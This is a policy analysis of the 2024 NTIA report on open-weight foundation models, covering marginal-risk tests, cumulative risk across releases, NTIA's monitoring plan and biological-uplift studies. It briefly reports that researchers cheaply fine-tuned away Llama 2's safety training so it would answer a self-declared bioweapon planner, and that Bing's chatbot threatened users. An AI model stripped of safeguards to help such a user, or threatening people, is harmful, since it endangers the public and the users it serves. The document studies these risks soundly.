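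Two experiments from 2023 show that safety training gave published models little protection. Gade and colleagues, whose study NTIA cites, removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while preserving the model's performance. Gopal and colleagues spent $200 on computing to fine-tune the larger Llama 2 70B. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), they aimed to stop the model from refusing to answer virology questions from a user who had openly said they were planning to release a bioweapon. Neither experiment shows whether the answers would have been much use to that user.

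A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous information. The developers of Evo, an open model for designing DNA, RNA and proteins, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. Less than a month after Evo's release, somebody had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. Gene therapy researchers use these viruses routinely, so this wasn't an attack. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security took it as a sign that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous capability is "far from final".

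A company that runs its own model can check the data people send for fine-tuning, or mix in examples that reinforce safe behaviour. NTIA found that these defences don't work reliably once the weights are public. Closed safeguards fail too, as the marginal-risk side argues, so the gap between open and closed models is smaller than it would be if closed safeguards were perfect, but there is still a gap.

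Tamper resistance, meaning safeguards that survive attempts to remove them, could narrow it further. In 2024 researchers were working on ways to make a model forget dangerous information and to make harmful fine-tuning more expensive. NTIA thought such methods might help but said little was known about how well different safeguards worked. OpenAI didn't rely on them when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers used a test that assumed other people would get past the safeguards. They fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and judged the release on the result.

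### What waiting is worth

The first argument for caution starts from the fact that nobody can take the weights back:

1. A developer that keeps its weights private can publish them later, but one that has published them can't undo it.
2. Nobody knows how dangerous the next models will be, and more time for testing would help to settle it.
3. So publishing now has a cost that doesn't appear in an estimate of today's risk, namely the lost chance to decide later with better information.

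Economists call this option value. As an invented example, suppose publishing a model now would bring benefits worth 10, with a 10 percent chance of enabling harm of 80. The expected gain is 10 minus 8, or 2, so publishing looks right on today's evidence. Now suppose a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefits to 7. The developer would then publish only if the model was safe, which has a 90 percent chance. The expected gain from waiting is 0.9 × 7, or 6.3, so waiting is clearly better, even though the expected marginal harm of publishing now is less than the benefit.

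The example depends on people learning a lot during the year, and open weights are one of the ways they learn. NTIA argued that banning their release would make it harder for researchers, regulators and companies to gather the evidence they needed. Researchers were still worried about this in 2026. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House who co-wrote the 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Structured access might replace some of what researchers would lose, but the company would still decide who gets access.

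Waiting also means that some products don't get built. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) told NTIA that restrictions would slow innovation, reduce competition, and be ineffective against the risks. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* also cites the training costs that open weights save, though NVIDIA isn't a neutral party because it sells the chips that run these models. Nobody seems to have measured these losses well enough to weigh them against the chance of a catastrophe.

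Foreign developers are the biggest problem for the argument. If a developer abroad is about to publish an equally capable model, the harm in the example happens whatever the American developer does, and the only effect of waiting is to lose 3 of the benefits. Hugging Face told NTIA that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed model. One such open model, Falcon-180B, came from a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi. By 2025 OpenAI was comparing gpt-oss with three open models from China, so this objection is stronger now than when NTIA asked for comments.

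Delaying a release can still be useful because it can give people time to prepare. OpenAI compared this to how security researchers who find a software flaw keep it quiet until the owner has fixed it. The developer of a dangerous AI model could warn the companies that run critical infrastructure, or give them early access so that they could improve their defences.

The time available depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put the lag at about a year and a half. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, thought rising costs and secrecy might lengthen it. The AI Security Institute's 2026 estimate of four to seven months covers only cyber tasks, so the figures aren't quite comparable, but they suggest that holding back one American model would gain less time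 now than in 2024.

### Evidence that comes too late

The second argument is about when evidence appears:

1. Most evidence about what an open model adds comes from studying models that developers have already released.
2. Once a model is out, a restriction can do little about it.
3. A government that waits for proof of harm will therefore tend to get the proof when it can no longer use it.

NTIA accepted most of this argument. It wrote that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction "might arise only after" developers had released the models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made the same point about biology, calling the current abilities of open models "a poor proxy" for their abilities in the near future.

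The centre accepted that marginal risk was worth considering and cited Kapoor and colleagues on it. It also accepted that the small studies so far hadn't found that language models gave people planning a biological attack a statistically significant advantage. But it pointed out that none of those studies had tested a model purposely trained on virology papers, or a language model together with a biological design tool. Laboratory work was also getting easier, because machines could do more of it and people could rent some of them remotely. So a study that found no added risk in 2023 might be a poor guide to the risk from a better model used in a more automated laboratory.

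Under Kapoor and colleagues' framework, an analyst can compare a model with existing tools before its release, without waiting for an attack. The closed models that usually come first also give some idea of what open ones will soon be able to do. This approach works well for capabilities that somebody has thought to test, but less well for unexpected ones. Seger and colleagues noted that people had often discovered what a model could do only after its release.

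Forecasts of danger can also be wrong. OpenAI held back GPT-2 for fear of misuse that didn't appear on any significant scale. The mistake did little harm because OpenAI released the model after a short delay. Withholding a much more useful model for years because of a bad forecast would do far more harm, which is a reason to give any restriction a mandatory review date.

### Who has to prove what

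The third argument concerns what happens when nobody knows the answer:

1. If governments may restrict a model only after someone has shown that it adds serious risk, then a lack of evidence always counts in favour of release.
2. Evidence can be lacking because nobody has looked for it, or because the companies that have it don't publish it.
3. So the rule can favour release even when the risk is high, and the public bears the cost of the mistake.

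Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell made a broader version of this argument, about AI regulation in general, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They objected mainly to treating the existing evidence as a fair sample, because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are much easier to measure than others, and technology firms fund much of the research. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023.

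They also compared recent statements about AI with older ones about tobacco and climate change. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows how an industry can use a demand for proof to delay regulation, but not that everyone who asks for proof is doing so. The evidence against smoking was already strong in 1965, whereas the evidence on open models in 2024 was thin.

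Casper and colleagues criticized the academics more specifically, writing that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* didn't disclose that 5 of its 17 authors had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. The companies included Meta and Databricks. In October 2024 the article gained a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't name them. Readers should have had this information, though it doesn't make the article's reasoning wrong. Databricks had told NTIA that developers should be free to publish weights "even at the frontier level".

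*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for instance by making them register a model or report its risks. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, and a ban on publishing weights would be one, so the paper does not clearly support restricting open models. But they argue that weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

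They list 15 policies of this kind, including independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the United States had one of the 15 fully in place, a government AI institute, while the European Union had nine. Most of the 15 would apply just as well to open developers. The main exception is regular reporting on how people use a model, which would burden open developers more than closed ones, a problem Bommasani and colleagues had raised about such rules.

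The academics reply that strictly requiring developers to prove a model is safe would be unworkable. A developer can't prove that nobody will ever find a dangerous use for a general-purpose model, so a government that demanded such proof would in effect ban open release. Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor, in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, also argued that there was no past data to check estimates of the risk from AI as capable as people. But governments could avoid demanding proof of either danger or safety by requiring a developer to run reasonable tests before publishing the most capable models, and stepping in only if the results were bad.

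### What the cautious commenters asked for

Most of the cautious comments to NTIA were closer to this middle position than to a ban:

| Commenter | Position on open weights | What they wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Center for AI Policy | Restrict high-risk models | Keep those models' weights from becoming widely available, and forecast better when highly capable AI will arrive |
| Barrett | Delay release until there is enough confidence in safety | Secured or structured access first, then publication if no substantial harm emerges |
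| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Prepare restrictions but don't impose them yet | Biosecurity tests, and narrow export controls ready for use |
| OpenAI | No special restriction | Risk tests for the most expensive models, open or closed, and stronger defences in society |

Of these, the Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) contains the most direct call for a restriction, which would cover only high-risk models. Barrett's advice, as NTIA quotes it, was about what developers should do. The RAND passages that NTIA quotes explain structured access and note that published weights can help safety research. They also warn that anyone who tries to control open models should consider which foreign developers could build equally capable ones, but they don't call for a restriction.

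OpenAI wanted developers of models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create to assess catastrophic risks, and to reduce any high risk before releasing a model in any form. Cheaper models would be exempt, because testing could use up much of a small developer's budget. It said tests of open models should include the ways a malicious user might modify them. OpenAI said there wasn't yet enough evidence to know whether catastrophic risks were close. If a future open model proved dangerous, OpenAI thought the best protection might be outside the model, such as better checks by companies that make DNA to order.

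The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave the clearest account of what should trigger a restriction. It named two capabilities, which were making it substantially easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, and to create new or enhanced biological agents that could start a pandemic. The Commerce Department could conceivably use its export-control powers to stop developers from publishing the weights of such a model, since the government had occasionally used them against the publication of software and computer files, in cases the centre called rare and controversial. The centre asked NTIA to work out in advance which capabilities would justify controls, and whether similar models would be available from countries the United States couldn't control.

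## What the NTIA report decided and how it changed the academic test

In July 2024, NTIA concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to show either that the government should restrict open weights or that restrictions would never be appropriate. It advised President Biden not to restrict the weights of dual-use foundation models "at this time", to monitor the risks, and to keep open the option of restricting some classes of model later.

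This treats the evidence even-handedly, but NTIA's advice favours continued release while it is unclear whether restrictions are justified. NTIA reasoned that a ban would cut off research and that the government had long supported wide access to digital technology. It said restrictions on access "should require significant evidence of risk", and that officials should consider intervening only when the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. When risks and benefits are evenly balanced, this rule favours release, as did the academics' advice to policymakers.

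The government commits to very little by saying that restrictions might be right one day, since nobody could prove that they would be wrong for every future model. A fact sheet from NTIA (2024) describes the rest of the advice rather narrowly, as a recommendation not to restrict weights for "currently available systems". If this means models whose weights are already public, the government gives up almost nothing, because nobody can recall those weights. But the report's recommendation also covers models that developers hadn't yet released, so a company could publish a much more capable one the following month without asking permission.

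### What NTIA found about each risk

NTIA went through the possible harms subject by subject. Its answer was usually that the added risk was unclear:

| Subject | What NTIA concluded about open models in 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No current model, open or closed, helped more than the internet, but future ones might |
| Cyberattacks | Added risk unclear; help with phishing and similar tricks might matter most in the near term |
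| Foreign military and intelligence use | Open weights could weaken the effect of US controls on chip exports, by an unknown amount |
| NCII and CSAM | Open models add risk beyond closed models and existing technology |
| Political deepfakes | Some added risk, but people can already make them with closed models |
| Disinformation | Experts disagree, partly because distribution may matter more than production |
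| Discrimination | More research needed |

NTIA also credited open models with benefits to safety research, outside audits and cyber defence. It expected them to increase competition among companies that build products on AI, but not much among those that train the most advanced models, since training still takes so much computing power. It wrote that models were changing too fast to say whether open weights brought more marginal risk than marginal benefit, either overall or within a single subject.

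Executive Order 14110 had also named the evasion of human control as a danger. In an endnote, NTIA called the risk speculative and said AI agents (systems that act with some independence) couldn't yet carry out complex tasks alone. It saw particular reason for concern about open models, because people can run them with more permissions than the developer intended, but said it couldn't yet discuss the subject meaningfully. The Princeton–Stanford paper had also left out AI takeover, so neither document contains a real analysis of this danger.

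### The three options

NTIA weighed restriction against two alternatives: monitoring, and accepting or promoting openness.

A restriction could take many forms, such as a ban on publishing certain weights, export controls or compulsory staged release. The case for restriction was that malicious people would find it harder to adapt a model for something like a biological weapon, and rival countries would find it harder to build on American work. But NTIA expected restrictions to slow research, including research on safety and bias, and perhaps to push investment and talent abroad. The risks would also persist if other countries kept releasing comparable models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts had found for open-source software.

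Several of these objections depend on how broad the restriction is. NTIA accepted that a rule aimed at particular classes of model might cost less than a general one, but didn't work out what such a rule would look like or cost. This is a gap in the analysis, because most of the cautious commenters wanted a narrow rule.

Monitoring would give the government time to hire experts and let it aim any later response at a specific risk, while people kept the benefits of open models. NTIA acknowledged that monitoring would cost a lot and that compulsory disclosures could burden small companies and expose trade secrets. A badly run program could also spend the money without reducing the risk much.

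The remaining option was to leave open models alone or promote them, such as through subsidies or government purchasing. This would burden developers least and might help academics regain some ground from private companies. But NTIA thought it would leave the government unable to track the risks or prepare for them. If a model did create a new biological or cyber threat, anyone from a foreign state to an amateur could use that model.

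From the New World's *Doomsday Isn't Coming, But Politicization Might Be*, an article favourable to open models, remarked that NTIA had listed three approaches and taken the middle one "in classic agency report style". This is partly fair, but the choice was less of a compromise than it looks. NTIA also recommended supporting openness and suggested subsidies, which it had listed under the third option, as one way to do so. Monitoring open models and leaving them alone differed in what the government would do next, but a developer could publish weights in August 2024 under either approach.

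### How NTIA changed the definition of marginal risk

NTIA quoted Kapoor and colleagues' definition of marginal risk, which covers only intentional misuse, in its chapter on harms to society. For the report as a whole it set three conditions of its own. A risk or benefit counts as marginal only if it meets all of them:

1. It differs in size between dual-use foundation models with public weights and those without.
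2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, such as search engines, or for AI models that don't meet the legal definition, such as small ones.
3. It comes from future open models, over and above the open models already released.

The two tests differ in several ways:

| | Princeton–Stanford paper | NTIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison with closed models | Yes | Yes |
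| Comparison with existing technology | Yes | Yes, and with AI models outside the legal definition |
| Comparison with earlier open models | Possible | Required, mainly for decisions about restricting weights |
| Harms covered | Intentional misuse | Also accidental harms, such as bias, and effects on foreign relations |
| Benefits | Outside the six-step framework | Judged by the same conditions as risks |

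NTIA improved the test by counting benefits in the same way as risks. The academics had admitted that their framework couldn't be used to weigh the two against each other, which an official deciding whether to restrict a model has to do. NTIA didn't provide a way to measure benefits or risks, but it did require the comparison.

The comparison with earlier open models makes the order of release matter. Suppose two companies publish equally capable models a year apart, and closed models and other technology don't change in between. If they are compared only with closed models and search engines, both models add the same risk. Under NTIA's conditions, the earlier model may add a lot of risk and the later one adds none, because anyone can already download the first.

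NTIA reasoned that a restriction works best on models that haven't been released yet, so before imposing one, officials should ask whether the new models would be substantially more dangerous, or more beneficial, than those people already have. It added that this comparison mattered most for policies that restrict weights, and less for other measures. The comparison makes sense for deciding about a single model, because there is little point in keeping a model private if people can download an equally dangerous one for free.

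### How small increases add up

Problems arise when officials apply the same test to one release after another. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack in any given year is 1 percent, and the government will restrict a model only if it would raise that chance by more than 0.5 percentage points over the models already available. Ten developers release open models one after another, each a little more capable than the last, and each raises the yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points.

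| Release | Increase over models already available | Increase since the start | Total yearly risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.2 points | 0.4 points | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.2 points | 0.6 points | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.2 points | 1.0 points | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.2 points | 2.0 points | 3.0% |

Each of the ten releases adds less than the 0.5-point threshold, but together they triple the yearly risk to 3 percent. If officials had compared each model with the original level of risk, the third release would have crossed the threshold. Blocking that release and any later ones would have held the risk at 1.4 percent.

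The example assumes that each model adds some risk and that defences don't improve. A fixed baseline also has problems. It would block the third model partly because of the risk the first two had added, and would prevent only 0.2 points of risk. If a foreign company released a similar model a month later, blocking the third would prevent almost nothing. The moving baseline is better for estimating what restricting one model would achieve, and the fixed one for estimating how dangerous open models have become overall. A government needs to know both, and NTIA's three conditions provide only the first.

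Researchers were already worried about baselines before the report came out. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (June 2024) argued that marginal risk was usually the better measure where AI makes an existing danger worse, but that it needed a clear definition of the baseline, including whether the baseline contains competitors' models. If each company's baseline includes the models it expects competitors to release, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The paper also recommended stating increases in absolute terms, since 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more from shark attacks.

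Later work described the build-up of risk more directly. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available. It warns that against the second baseline, each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contradicts NTIA's condition about earlier open models. It says that decisions on open-weight releases can't depend on comparisons with the previous open release, and calls relying on them "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

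The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* points out that developers can also stay under a threshold by moving in smaller steps. In its example, one model that raised the risk by 2 points would fail the test, while ten models that together raised it by the same amount would pass. The post mentions limiting how fast a developer may increase the risk, though its author hadn't seen anyone propose this. A combined limit for all developers would address the problem more directly, but someone would have to divide the allowance among them.

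Even a model that only matches existing ones can add some risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) studied a related practice, in which AI companies allow themselves to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. They argued that this leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if people who want to do harm know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They doubted that these conditions would usually hold, since an attacker might, for instance, have heard only of the better-known model.

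At least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. Microsoft's framework, for example, compares a new model with the tools people already have, including open-weight models. An open release can therefore make the next closed model look less risky as well. Williams and colleagues found the practice odd by the standards of other industries, where an airline, for instance, would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

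According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than models already available, open or closed. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without publishing comparable tests. OpenAI was applying its own policy, not NTIA's, but a series of releases like this could increase total risk even if each model is judged to add little to the risk from those already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists this problem as unsolved.

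NTIA wrote that judging models by marginal risk doesn't make it "wise to distribute an unsafe open model" just because equally unsafe systems already exist. It said the risks of both open and closed models needed managing, perhaps in different ways.

The caveat is a good answer to a developer who says that one more dangerous model can't matter. It doesn't answer the objection about small increases, because NTIA never said how officials should apply the caveat. The three conditions set no limit on total risk, and under the condition about earlier releases, a model as unsafe as those already released still adds no marginal risk. In the example, an official could cite the caveat at each of the ten releases and still have no rule for stopping any of them.

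### The clearest harm was mostly outside the report's scope

NTIA used 10 billion parameters as its rough dividing line for the order's size condition. The image generators that people use to make NCII are far smaller. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million parameters, and the largest version of Stable Diffusion at the time had about 3 billion. NTIA knew of no open text-to-image model above 10 billion.

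NTIA discussed the harm anyway, acknowledging that its chapter on harms to society extrapolated from models too small to fall within its scope. It agreed with Kapoor and colleagues that open models had made NCII worse, and found that these models let people produce NCII and CSAM so quickly and in such quantities that moderators and police couldn't keep up. It also noted that a closed model had produced the fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024.

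Under NTIA's conditions, NCII counts as a marginal risk of a large open model only if that model makes the problem worse than small models and the open models already in circulation do. The existing small models do enough harm that a new model might not add much. NCII therefore gave NTIA hardly any grounds for restricting dual-use foundation models, even though it was the risk for which NTIA had its firmest finding.

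NTIA found insufficient evidence for restricting one legal category of large models, but it did not find that open weights cause no serious added harm. It made no recommendation either way on restricting the weights of small image generators. The measures it suggested that are relevant to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), such as better content moderation and support for victims, apply after the images exist or when people try to share them.

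NTIA also used the gap to argue against badly designed restrictions, since a rule based on size would miss these models. The same problem arises in biology, where the model Evo has 7 billion parameters and some design tools have only hundreds of millions. NTIA thought sufficiently capable tools of this kind belonged in the discussion whatever their size. It recommended that the government consider ten factors when deciding what to monitor, including a model's size, the computing power used to train it, the quality of its training data, the kinds of information it can process and how many people use it.

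### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA's monitoring plan is a cycle with three stages. In the first, the government would collect evidence by standardising tests and audits, paying for outside research and doing its own. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models need testing before their developers publish the weights, with the results made public where possible.

Much of this evidence would come from closed models. The abilities of leading closed models are a good guide to what open ones will do later, so NTIA wanted audits of closed models that were ahead of the best open ones. It said the government should encourage these audits, and require them where it had the legal power. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body that planned to test leading models before and after release, would do some of the auditing.

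Officials would keep a file on each danger, with one or more warning signs, a threshold for each sign and a list of possible responses. The files should also cover unlikely dangers. Some of the signs would be technical, such as whether AI agents can act on the outside world, and others would concern society, such as how easily people can get dangerous materials.

In the second stage, officials compare the evidence with the thresholds. They also estimate the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the time the government has to act after leading closed models gain an ability and before open models do.

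Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and open models usually follow a year later. If writing a rule and bringing it into force takes nine months, officials have to find the ability and decide how to respond by the end of March. With a six-month lag, they would already be too late unless they had prepared the rule in advance. Commenters disagreed about how long the lag was, and Meta told NTIA that nobody could estimate it in general. There would be no lag if an open developer reached a new ability first, and officials couldn't make use of a lag if they had no way to test closed models.

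In the third stage, the government would act if a threshold has been crossed and the risks substantially outweigh the benefits. The strictest measure would stop all public access to a model, even through a developer's interface. A milder one would let the public use the model on the developer's servers but not download the weights. The government could also require hosting sites to keep restricted weights off their platforms. But NTIA expected that in many cases the best measure would not involve the weights. For example, if a model helps people make a dangerous object, controlling the materials may be better.

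Two gaps that NTIA acknowledged weaken the plan considerably. NTIA set no thresholds, so nobody could say in July 2024 which finding would lead to a restriction. It also wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. The government therefore couldn't yet carry out NTIA's main recommendation, but it could follow the advice not to restrict weights without new staff or money. If nobody built the monitoring capacity, the result would be close to the hands-off approach that NTIA had rejected.

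### The decision grid

An appendix shows how officials might get from evidence to action. The imagined danger is that AI models let more people make a weapon. Officials would ask how much training someone needs to make one with a model's help, and how hard it is to get the materials. The possible responses have numbers:

- 0: do nothing.
- 1: restrict open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model.
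- 2: restrict access to specific materials.
- 3: put security controls on the fine-tuning of closed models with certain kinds of data, such as biological data.

| Where someone can get the materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctoral degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
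| Specialist supplier, light legal controls | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In NTIA's worked example, a person with a specialised master's degree could use a language model to make a weapon with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions. The grid gives "1 or 2" for this case, meaning the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. The result is the same if the supplier faces light controls, such as having to track purchases.

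Suppose the government then restricts the materials and requires both buyers and sellers to have a licence. The same person is now in the bottom row, where the answer is to do nothing, so the model can stay public. If a better model later lets a hobbyist make the weapon even under those rules, the only remaining answer is to restrict models. The grid reflects the academics' view that governments should often strengthen other defences before restricting model weights, but it also shows when those defences are no longer enough.

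It also handles small increases better than the three conditions do. The columns describe who can make a weapon with the models that exist, however many releases that took. If ten small improvements lowered the necessary training from a doctorate to none, officials would see the change in the grid even if no single model had done much. For this to work, they would have to keep checking what people can do with all the available models, not just the latest one. They would also have to act before the average person could make the weapon, because by then the models responsible might already be public.

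The grid is only a template, and NTIA said it wasn't suggesting specific thresholds or responses. Some entries are hard to explain. For example, the grid lists controls on fine-tuning closed models as an option when a hobbyist can buy materials from a lightly controlled supplier, but not when someone with a master's degree can. Such controls would also do little about a model that people had already downloaded. Officials would need to settle these details for each real weapon, and NTIA wanted specialists in other agencies to do it.

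### First reactions

Groups that favoured open models were pleased with the report. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, called the recommendation "an important policy landmark" and welcomed the plan to expand the government's ability to monitor AI. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024) praised the focus on marginal risk in particular. In a statement reported by MeriTalk, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology agreed that there wasn't yet enough evidence of new risks to justify restrictions, and thought the evidence of benefits was much clearer. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research organisations, also responded warmly.

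The administration also presented the report as support for openness. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described it as "embracing openness" in a statement quoted in FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks*. FedScoop called the report inconclusive on whether restrictions were needed, which is closer to the report's text. In O'Brien (2024), *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now*, NTIA head Alan Davidson said that there had been "a strong narrative about risk" a year earlier and that the report took a more balanced view.

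Some supporters of open models had hoped for a stronger endorsement. From the New World complained that NTIA had dismissed wholehearted advocacy of open source along with near-term restrictions. It argued that the United States couldn't expect to keep a large research lead over China and should try to make sure that the best models on the world market were American, which open weights would help it do.

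Those who wanted restrictions seem to have said less publicly about the report. NTIA planned something close to the forecasting that the Center for AI Policy had asked for in March, but put off deciding on restrictions until there was more evidence.

In September, Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, defended the report against the charge that it merely told the government to wait and see. In *NTIA's Balanced Approach*, Venzke (2024) supported leaving the weights unrestricted but thought that people who used open models harmfully should still face regulation, as should the developers in some cases. He read the report as a call to invest, "and soon", in the staff and systems needed for monitoring.

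## Whether the evidence supported the report, then and now

NTIA's advice to leave open weights unrestricted depended partly on what open models could do in 2024. The most important claim to get right was NTIA's statement that no current model, open or closed, offered any "uplift" over the internet for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than without it. Researchers usually measure it by giving a model to some people and not to others, then comparing the results. By early 2024 two public studies had done this for biological weapons, and both were small.

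### The two studies available in early 2024

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, describe an exercise they ran at the research organisation RAND. Twelve teams of three researchers each played a group planning a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a 2023 language model. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. Eight experts in biology or security judged how feasible the plans were, and Mouton and colleagues combined these judgements into a viability score out of 9.

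The teams with a model averaged 3.30, and the teams without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that a gap at least this big would occur 64 percent of the time if models made no difference. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

However, only four of the teams worked without a model, so the comparison is very uncertain. Based on the published team scores, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of having a model runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. A study of this size would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement only if models raised the score by at least about 1.4 points, or 40 percent of the internet-only average. So the exercise is decent evidence against a dramatic effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

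Differences between the teams made a moderate effect even harder to detect. Three extra teams took part, all with a model. The members of one were very skilled with language models but had no background in biology. Their plan scored highest of all, though fewer experts judged it, and they did well mainly by reading scientific papers. The other two teams, which knew little about either biology or language models, came last and third from last. Mouton and colleagues thought that who was on a team probably mattered much more than whether it had a model.

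OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists, who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. Each person had up to five hours for five written tasks about different stages of creating a biological threat, and specialists marked the answers out of 10.

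Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that it wasn't statistically significant. The researchers had made many comparisons, a few of which can look significant by luck, so they followed the usual practice of requiring stronger evidence for each one. They wrote in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if they had tested nothing else.

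OpenAI acknowledged that the trial, with about 25 people in each group, could detect only very large effects. It also pointed out that the usual statistical methods aim to avoid false alarms, whereas in this field a missed danger may do far more harm. A statistically non-significant result from such a small trial is therefore weak reassurance.

### NTIA's claim of no uplift

These studies supported only the conclusion that nobody had yet shown that language models gave people much more help with biological weapons than the internet did. NTIA went further and said that no current model gave any more help than the internet did. Kapoor and colleagues had been more careful. They reported in a footnote that the two studies had found no significant increase in access to the information needed for an attack, and added that information might not be the main obstacle.

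The endnote to NTIA's sentence contains only a counterexample and no supporting evidence. The counterexample is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold can predict protein shapes that nobody has published, so comparing it with a web search makes little sense. This is a reason to doubt NTIA's sentence, though it doesn't show that AlphaFold would help anyone make a weapon.

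NTIA was more careful elsewhere on the same page. Citing the RAND study, it wrote that it remained unclear how the weapons information available from open models compared with that available from closed models and search engines. It also warned that earlier tests might not cover every open model. Both statements fit the evidence, and they are hard to reconcile with the claim of no uplift.

NTIA would probably have given the same advice if it had written the sentence accurately. The only sign of uplift was mild and came from GPT-4, a closed model that was better than the open models of early 2024. People would still have needed a laboratory and the skill to work in one. But NTIA's wording made an open question look settled, on the danger where a mistake could kill the most people.

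### What later studies found about biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what people could do in a real laboratory, whereas the 2024 studies tested only what people could write down. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that model how a scientist produces a virus, using a harmless virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

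Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without, so the trial found no benefit on this measure. But so few people succeeded in either group that even a large effect would have been hard to detect. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group would succeed. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

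There were some signs that models helped with smaller steps. In the task of growing human cells, 69 percent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results of all the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

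Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This makes sense for work where it helps to watch someone do it. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also compared people using a model and the internet with people using only the internet. It recommends that future studies focus more on how models help people than on whether the difference is statistically significant.

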